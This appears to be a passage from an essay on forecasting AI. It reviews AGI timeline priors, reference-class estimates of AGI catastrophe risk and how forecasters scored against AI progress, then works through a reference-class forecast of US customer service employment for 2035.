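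Davidson combined these versions, with a 10 percent weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent. His central estimate for 2100 was 20 percent, with a range of 5 to 35 percent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the method useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson has a fair answer to part of this objection. If a forecaster sets *p* so that the chance of success within 20 years is 10 percent, it makes little difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecaster still has to use judgment to choose the 10 percent.

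A more serious weakness is that the formula leaves out how much AI has improved. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the same inputs with 71 failed years give 10/380, or 2.6 percent, for the decade to 2036. Six years of AI progress since GPT-3 would thus have slightly lowered the estimated chance of AGI in any given year. The versions based on research and computing include the added effort but not its results. Davidson acknowledges that some people give the most weight to evidence of how close AGI is, and offers his estimate as a starting point to combine with that evidence.

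### Reference classes for catastrophe

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* applies a similar approach to the damage superhuman AGI might do. Its reference classes include asteroids, defective products and the arrival of humans among other animals. These are the estimates relevant to human extinction over fifty years.

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
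| Newly arrived, more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of killing everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

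The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within one class, the result depends on the method of averaging. Using a geometric mean lowers the figure for intelligent species from 6.7 to 0.5 percent.

No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on what the forecaster assumed beforehand. Freitas-Groff uses a standard assumption under which *n* harmless inventions imply a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1) from the next. Seven harmless inventions would give 6.3 percent and 81 would give 0.6 percent, which is almost exactly the range in the table. From the same history, a forecaster who groups inventions into a few broad categories will therefore estimate a risk from AGI about ten times as high as one who counts many inventions separately.

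Depending on how the classes are combined, the estimated probability that AGI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the estimated share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranges from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas-Groff concludes that the danger is too large to dismiss as speculation, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above one half.

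Freitas-Groff describes the document as rough, and some of its averages need correcting. The average for AI's future share of the economy is given as 30.5 percent, although its lowest input was 34.3 percent. A more basic cause of the wide spread is disagreement over whether AGI would act more like an intelligent species or like an asteroid, which the reference classes make easier to see but can't settle. Freitas-Groff notes that people who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more. An asteroid has no goals and can't respond to resistance, so it is a good comparison only if AGI would be dangerous by accident.

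### What the tournament's forecasters expected

Forecasts for a few years ahead can be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions and tried to persuade each other. Some of their answers could serve as inputs to the Direct Approach model, which the research group Epoch AI built to estimate when AI will transform the economy. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares those answers with Epoch's own inputs, which extend past trends.

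| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |
| Yearly improvement in the efficiency of training | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Median date for transformative AI in Epoch's model | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The superforecasters' estimates thus push the model's forecast of transformative AI back by almost three decades. But the superforecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model. With their inputs, it gives a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, while they themselves gave less than 4 percent when the question defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15 percent in a year. Their answers also varied a lot with the milestone. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave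 a 50 percent chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, while Hadshar reports that they gave a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070.

Their spending forecast was too low. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch's estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, are $43 million and $50 million, so OpenAI had probably spent more than $35 million before the tournament closed. The forecasters couldn't have known this, because nobody had published the cost. The experts' median of $60 million was closer.

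Later figures for total investment also suggest much faster growth. According to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help grade AI predictions, the largest cloud companies' capital spending rose from about $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, and in April 2026 they were planning to spend more than $700 billion that year. At 11 percent growth a year, spending would have reached only $276 billion by 2026. This spending covers running AI as well as training it, so it is only indirect evidence about the cost of a training run.

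Hadshar also calculated the tournament's growth rates from forecasts for 2024 and 2050, and a low average may be right over such a long period. If the cost of a training run grew 91 percent a year from $60 million in 2024, it would reach about $1,300 trillion in 2050, far more than the world's annual output today. Growth that fast has to slow well before then, but the superforecasters were probably wrong to expect it to slow immediately.

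### How the forecasts scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

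Across all subjects, superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group. The most and least accurate short-term forecasters had similar opinions about the risk of human extinction, so short-term accuracy did not indicate whose long-term views to trust.

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting how it would do on tests of its abilities. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

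| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
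| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for mathematics and machine learning research were almost exactly right, and the one for software repairs was too high. But OpenAI's o3 model had already beaten some of the starting scores when the survey showed them to people. In mathematics, it had raised the score from 2 to 24 percent. Forecasters who had heard the news therefore had less of the improvement left to predict. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

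Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July.

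Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, less than two years later.

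Some forecasts erred the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI automates AI research during 2027. They first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted, then raised the estimate to about 75 percent when more data arrived. But they still underestimated revenue. According to Todd, their scenario had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

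Open Philanthropy also found no overall bias when it pooled the questions in an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The misses that Todd describes also aren't independent, because most of them could have been caused by a single surprise, the faster progress after 2024. A dozen low forecasts from the same 18 months are weaker evidence of a general bias than a dozen from different decades would be.

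### Did base rates cause the misses?

People use "base rate" for two different ways of forecasting a growing quantity. With a base rate of levels, forecasters expect the quantity to stay near its past values, or an event to happen as often as before. With a trend, they expect the *rate of change* to continue. If the largest training run costs $10 million and costs have grown by 60 percent a year, the first method gives a forecast of about $10 million in four years, and the second gives $66 million.

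Hadshar quotes at length the written reasons that the tournament's forecasters gave. One team explained that its lower spending estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Another thought that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Both teams based their forecasts on existing spending levels, and both forecasts were too low.

For training efficiency, however, one team used "base rate" to mean a trend, a doubling every 16 months, and most of the team extended it. This produced some of the tournament's higher forecasts. Another team objected that such fast improvement is hard to sustain and that "such levels usually revert to the mean". That objection also relies on a reference class, made up of past trends, and the base rate is how often fast ones continued. The class is reasonable to consult, but the team gave no list of trends or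 count of how many had slowed.

Many of the other reasons forecasters gave for low forecasts did not involve base rates. They argued that companies were cutting costs, that developers were running out of text to train on, and that better algorithms would make large training runs unnecessary. These are inside views, and some were well informed. For example, researchers were seriously studying the shortage of text in 2022. But these arguments led to the same error as anchoring on past costs, so replacing base rates with causal reasoning would not have been enough to fix the forecasts.

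The superforecasters did expect some technologies to advance. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than theirs on carbon capture and less accurate on AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on the whole set of questions using two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all forecasts did slightly better than assuming no change but showed no sign of beating the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, forecasters who departed from the trend were mostly no more accurate for doing so.

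Following a trend also requires choosing the right scale. Todd blames some of his errors on treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test as small, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10 to 20. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles every few months reaches 32 percent after four doublings, while a forecaster who adds two points each time expects 10. The doubling has to stop before 100 percent, so extrapolating this way only works while scores are low.

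Choosing which period to extrapolate from is harder. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but the forecasts were wrong because the new trend continued. Similarly, according to Epoch AI, many respondents to the 2025 survey extended revenue growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold. AI progress can exceed past trends, as it also did when OpenAI's pretraining loss fell suddenly in 2026.

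The same applies to the frequency of events. If mathematicians settle one in 170 notable open conjectures each year, about half of those open today will still be open in 118 years. That rate was accurate for a time when people did all the work. But Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, so the old rate is no longer much use for forecasting the next decade.

Superforecasters may have missed by more than experts because they earned their reputation on short-term questions about world events, where a base rate of levels works well. They were less cautious about AI's progress at forecasting, a subject they know better. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that superforecasters expected AI to beat their own forecasting benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. Even 2028 may have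 been too late. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that by July 2026 AI was statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the benchmark. This is only one question, but it suggests that familiarity with the subject matters at least as much as a general preference for base rates.

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

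### Capability and economic effects

Raising a forecast of AI's capabilities doesn't necessarily justify an equal change in a forecast of its effect on employment, as Hinton's prediction about radiologists showed. In the 2025 survey, some people expected public concern about technology to jump, partly because they thought AI would disrupt the job market, but concern hardly rose. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate optimists about AI progress predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict.

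Revenue is the main evidence against the view that forecasters expect economic effects too soon, because customers paid AI companies far more than even enthusiasts expected. But revenue only measures spending on AI, which may go to work that nobody did before. Todd found no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. So forecasters have clearly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, but the evidence that they expect economic effects too soon comes mostly from a few prominent predictions.

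*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A 69-year gap is hard to believe, since employers would have strong reasons to use machines that were better at everything. Some of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, because Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

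Todd predicted what FrontierMath scores would be in 2030, and scores came close to that level more than three years early. A forecaster who made the same mistake should now expect AI to become capable of customer service work sooner than they had predicted. But they should move their date for large job losses three years earlier only if companies are also adopting AI, and replacing staff with it, faster than expected.

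## How should a forecaster choose reference classes for a question about AI?

A forecaster makes most of the important decisions before doing any arithmetic. Forecasting how many customer service representatives the United States will employ in 2035 is a good worked example because the occupation is large, AI can do much of its work, and the government counts its workers every year.

### The measure and the date

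Customer service representatives answer questions, process orders and deal with complaints. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a survey of employers, counted 2,595,750 of them in May 2025. The Bureau's projections start from a higher figure for the same year, 2,666,000, because they include the self-employed and a few other groups. The household survey published by FRED counted 1,928,000 who worked full time.

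The trend also differs between these measures. Between 2019 and 2025, the count used for projections fell by 12 percent, while the full-time count fell by 2.5 percent. A forecaster who didn't choose a measure in advance could later pick whichever one made the forecast look right.

This forecast is for the employer survey's May 2035 figure. If the Bureau splits the category before then, the forecaster should add the parts together. Smaller changes to the definition are harder to correct for. The definition in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* covered people who provide information and resolve complaints. By the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, it specified "basic or scripted information" in response to routine enquiries. The survey also pools three years of responses, so a sudden change in how companies staff their support takes time to appear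 in full.

### Occupations that lost their main task

The first reference class needs a membership rule, written before anyone looks up the outcomes. An occupation belongs if it meets four conditions:

1. It was clerical or sales work in the United States.
2. One kind of task took up most of the working time.
3. A machine, or a customer using one, could do that task without the worker, and such machines were in common use when the period began.
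4. The same source counted the occupation at both ends of a period of about ten years. If several periods qualify, the earliest one counts.

Anyone who already knows what happened to typists can't write a truly blind rule for choosing cases, though having someone else apply the rule partly helps. The rule excludes telemarketers, whose number fell by 37 percent between 1999 and 2009, because the Bureau attributes their decline mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

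Seven of the occupations discussed so far or covered in Michael Handel's study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics meet the conditions. The figures for ticket agents, cashiers and tax preparers come from Handel's study, and those for the other four come from censuses and the bankers' association.

| Occupation | Technology | Period | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors | Office computers | 1990–2000 | −71.0% |
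| Reservation and ticket agents | Booking websites | 1999–2009 | −35.9% |
| Bank tellers | Cash machines | 1985–95 | −12.0% |
| Telephone operators | Dial telephones | 1930–40 | −5.2% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | Accounting software | 1990–2000 | −2.0% |
| Cashiers | Self-checkout | 2008–18 | +2.8% |
| Tax preparers | Tax software | 1999–2009 | +5.2% |

The average change is −16.9 percent. But these occupations mostly had the help of a growing workforce, and the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) expect total employment to grow by only 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. If it grew by about 10 percent in a typical past decade, which is a rough assumption, the corrected figure is

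0.831 × 1.035 / 1.10 = 0.782

or a fall of 21.8 percent.

Predicting each occupation from the average of the other six gives a typical error of 24 points, which is larger than the average fall. This class is therefore much more useful for estimating the range of possible outcomes than for estimating the most likely one.

### Clerical work as a whole

The second class is all office and administrative support work, whether or not a machine took over its main task. The Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares its forecasts for 2014–24 with a naive forecast in which every group keeps its share of employment. The naive forecast for office work was wrong by 2.07 percentage points, so its share must have changed by that much.

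In 2024 the group had 19.3 million of the country's 170.0 million jobs, or 11.4 percent, according to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). Its share in 2014 was therefore about 13.4 percent. Total employment grew by 13 percent over the decade, so the number of office jobs fell by only about 4 percent. If the share shrinks by the same proportion while the workforce grows by 3.5 percent, the result is

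(11.37 / 13.44) × 1.035 = 0.876

or a fall of 12.4 percent. The same loss of share looks about three times as bad when the workforce is growing slowly.

One decade provides little evidence for a forecast, and changes in occupational categories may affect the 2014 figure. But Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections*, reports that office work's share of employment also fell considerably between 2000 and 2019, so the decline was not limited to that decade.

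A group average also hides most of the variation between occupations. Handel followed 669 occupations of all kinds from 1999 to 2018. Among those that began with more than 250,000 jobs, 60 percent of the jobs were in occupations where employment changed by no more than 10 percent a decade. Only 5 percent were in occupations that shrank by a quarter or more. A very large fall in customer service jobs would be unusual by that standard, though it has happened to typists.

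### How accurate have official projections been?

The third class consists of the Bureau's own ten-year projections, compared with what happened. Between 2014 and 2024, the Bureau correctly projected whether occupational groups would grow or shrink 86 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than guessing growth every time, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of the 22 major groups grew. For detailed occupations, the Bureau was more accurate than the naive forecast in 475 cases and less accurate in 345.

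Atalay found that the Bureau's projections explained 16 percent of the differences in growth between occupations in 2000–10 and 26 percent in 2010–19. Adding Frey and Osborne's automation scores explained another 8 percent in the later period, so the Bureau had not fully allowed for automation. In one of its worst misses, it expected the number of telemarketers to grow by 7 percent in the 2010s, but the number fell by almost half.

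Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market*, concludes that the Bureau often gets the direction of change right but has understated the overall amount by a factor of two to three. For customer service, it has been wrong in both directions.

| Projection | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 2,252,400 | 2,651,900 | 2,972,600 in 2018 |
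| 2019–29 | 3,018,800 | 2,959,800 | 2,666,000 in 2025 |
| 2022–32 | 2,982,900 | 2,820,200 | 2,814,000 in 2024 |
| 2024–34 | 2,814,000 | 2,660,300 | 2,666,000 in 2025 |
| 2025–35 | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | Not yet known |

The 2022 figures come from an earlier edition of the Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives* page, and the 2024 projection comes from a careers page of the same name that repeats the Bureau's numbers. The fall that the Bureau projected for 2022–32 happened in two years, and nearly all of the fall it projected for 2024–34 happened in one.

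To turn this record into a forecast, one can correct the latest projection for past errors. Handel lists 16 occupations, including customer service, that earlier computing had already affected and that have both a projection and an outcome for 2008–18. Twelve ended the decade below the projection, and the average shortfall was 10.7 percent. The slow recovery from the 2008 recession explains part of it, since total employment also ended 3.2 percent below its projection. Removing that leaves a shortfall of 7.7 percent. The latest projection is a fall of 5.3 percent, so the corrected forecast is

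0.947 × 0.923 = 0.874

or a fall of 12.6 percent. Doubling or tripling the projected fall, as Heppner's finding suggests, gives a similar answer of 11 to 16 percent.

The correction may be too large. Handel took these occupations from books and articles about automation, many of which appeared after the decade had begun. Their writers may have chosen occupations that were already shrinking faster than expected.

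### Choosing the weights

A reference class should count for more if its causes resemble those at work in customer service. The ratings for this resemblance run from 1 for a poor match to 3 for a close one. They are judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Breadth of automation counts double because AI differs most from earlier office machines in this respect.

| Class | Demand | Breadth of automation (counts double) | Speed of adoption | Total | Weight | Forecast |
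|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations that lost their main task | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 50% | −21.8% |
| All clerical work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 20% | −12.4% |
| Corrected official projection | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 30% | −12.6% |

The official projection gets the top rating for demand because it accounts for expected growth in the industries that employ these workers. The other classes include services whose demand grew in very different ways. Demand for customer service is probably fairly fixed, as the teller case suggested. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on LessWrong, argues that there is "a lump of calls to answer", however cheap each one becomes.

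The evidence on breadth favours the first class. CMSWire's *Anthropic finds customer service reps among jobs most vulnerable to AI* reports that AI could automate or speed up more than 70 percent of customer service representatives' tasks, the second-highest share of any occupation. According to TechInformed, the Bureau puts customer service in its highest exposure category, along with 205 other occupations. But the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* page says that the categories do not forecast job losses or distinguish between replacing workers and helping them.

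Adoption could be faster than in any of the three classes, because a company can add AI to its existing telephone and chat systems. According to the LessWrong post, a call costs $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with an AI agent. The post also says that a few companies dismissed call centre workers and rehired them soon after because the technology wasn't good enough.

With these weights, the combined forecast is a fall of 17.2 percent, to 2.15 million jobs. Here is how it changes under other choices.

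| Choice | Change by 2035 | Jobs in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 50, 20 and 30 percent | −17.2% | 2.15 million |
| Equal weights | −15.6% | 2.19 million |
| Weights of 20, 30 and 50 percent | −14.4% | 2.22 million |
| Drop occupations that lost their main task | −12.5% | 2.27 million |
| Drop all clerical work | −18.4% | 2.12 million |
| Drop the official projection | −19.1% | 2.10 million |
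| Leave typists out of the first class | −12.9% | 2.26 million |
| Use the median of the first class instead of the average | −11.7% | 2.29 million |
| Start tellers in 1970 and telephone operators in 1920 | −7.6% | 2.40 million |

Removing typists, one case out of seven, changes the result almost as much as removing the whole class. The starting dates affect the result most. Cash machines were on sale by 1970 and AT&T began installing dial telephones around 1920, but neither was common yet. The number of tellers rose by 80 percent between 1970 and 1980, and the number of operators by 46 percent between 1920 and 1930. A rule that measures from the date a machine first goes on sale therefore makes automation look almost harmless to employment.

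Forecasters should argue about which cases belong in each reference class, and which date to count from in each case, before they argue about how to weight the classes. AI agents for customer service have been on sale for some time, which is a good reason to prefer the later dates. The three classes could also all give estimates that are too high, or all too low, and changing the weights wouldn't reveal that.

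### Adjusting for what is happening now

The employer survey counted 2,858,710 customer service representatives in May 2023 and 9.2 percent fewer two years later. In the second year, the number fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI fell by only 0.2 percent that same year, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Customer service employment therefore fell much faster than employment in exposed occupations in general.

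A fall of 17.2 percent over ten years is 1.9 percent a year. If employment kept falling at the recent rate of 4.8 percent a year, it would fall by 38.9 percent over the ten years, to 1.59 million. But part of the recent decline could be companies reversing a hiring boom, since full-time employment in the household survey rose by 16 percent between 2021 and 2023, then dropped by 10 percent in 2024 and barely changed in 2025.

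How far should two years of data move the forecast? Across the 16 occupations that Handel lists, the correlation between growth in 1999–2009 and growth in 2008–18 is 0.75, so occupations that shrink in one decade tend to keep shrinking in the next. Two years are a weaker guide than ten, and customer service itself reversed direction after growing by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018. A value of 0.5 seems reasonable. Kahneman and Tversky's formula for adjusting a class average then gives

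−17.2 + 0.5 × (−38.9 + 17.2) = −28.1 percent

or about 1.87 million jobs. A value of 0.3 would give 1.98 million and a value of 0.7 would give 1.75 million.

Call centre work may be growing elsewhere despite the American decline. CX Today's *Bombshell study finds that global contact center agent roles will increase* describes a 2025 forecast by the research firm Cavell that the number of agents worldwide would grow from 15.3 million to 16.8 million by 2029. Cavell also expected AI and other automation to prevent 1.9 million new agent jobs over that period.

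Call centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the increase is weak evidence that AI raises demand for call centre workers.

This growth does little to reassure American workers, because some of it may be work they used to do. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington as saying that AI makes it easier for countries to trade labour by helping with language. It also cites a study of about 5,000 support agents in which AI raised productivity by 14 percent. With that gain, a company can handle the same number of enquiries with 12 percent fewer agents (1 − 1/1.14), and it may hire more of them abroad.

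Call centres also employ only part of the occupation. The careers page lists finance and retail as the occupation's two largest employers, with about 35 percent of the jobs between them. Administrative and support services, which include specialised call centre companies, have another 15 percent. Some workers at bank and shop service desks deal with customers in person, which may protect their jobs for longer.

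We can roughly check the 28 percent fall by working out how many enquiries AI would have to settle. Suppose the number of enquiries stays constant, and those that still reach a person take 20 percent longer because they are harder. AI would then need to settle 40 percent of the enquiries that people handle now, since the remaining 60 percent would take 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 of the current working time. That is a modest requirement over ten years for a technology improving as fast as AI, so the fall is more likely to be larger than 28 percent than smaller.

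The errors in the 16 official projections had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If errors in this forecast are similar and roughly follow a bell curve, employment has an 80 percent chance of being between 1.3 and 2.4 million. The reasons to expect a larger fall make a range of 1.0 to 2.4 million more sensible.

### What would change the forecast?

The employer survey for May 2027 will show about 2.35 million if the number keeps falling by 4.8 percent a year, and about 2.5 million if it falls at the slower pace of the past cases. A forecaster should give more weight to the recent trend if the figure is near 2.35 million, and move the forecast back towards the three classes if it is near 2.5 million.

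Job advertisements may give an earlier signal, as the number of foals did for horses. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that American customer service postings are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall are above theirs. Customer service employment in the Philippines can help show whether automation or offshoring is responsible. If employment starts to fall there while also falling in America, automation is more likely to be the cause, and occupations that lost their main task deserve more weight. If Philippine employment keeps growing quickly, a class of occupations that moved abroad, such as computer programmers, would be worth adding.

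Companies' own records would be better still. A forecaster should give more weight to typists and ticket agents if AI settles most enquiries without human help and customers don't return with the same problem, and less if companies widely rehire staff. If cheaper support led customers to make far more enquiries that still needed a person, the cases in which employment grew would become more relevant.

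### When are past cases too unlike AI?

In nearly every case in the first class, the machine left people with a substantial part of the work. An AI agent that also handles the difficult enquiries would remove that protection, so the average of the seven cases would be of little use for predicting what followed.

The Bureau acknowledges a similar limit. Its method assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and the Bureau says the projections are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if progress is much faster. Lee (2026), in *Position*, adds that the relationship between exposure to AI and employment will probably change as AI improves, so a relationship that fits recent data well may not last.

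A practical sign that this point has come would be that several large companies in different industries have run customer service for a year or more with a small fraction of their former staff, counting those at home and abroad, and without a drop in quality. The forecaster should then stop reporting 1.87 million as a central estimate. As an illustration, if AI could settle 85 percent of the enquiries that people now handle, and the rest took 20 percent longer, companies would need only 18 percent of today's staff, or about 470,000 people. No weighting of the three classes could produce a fall that large.

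In that situation, a forecaster would be more honest to give a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.4 million. The past cases would still support the upper end, because they show how long companies and customers can take to stop using people for work that a machine can do. The lower end would have to come from evidence about what AI can do and what it costs.
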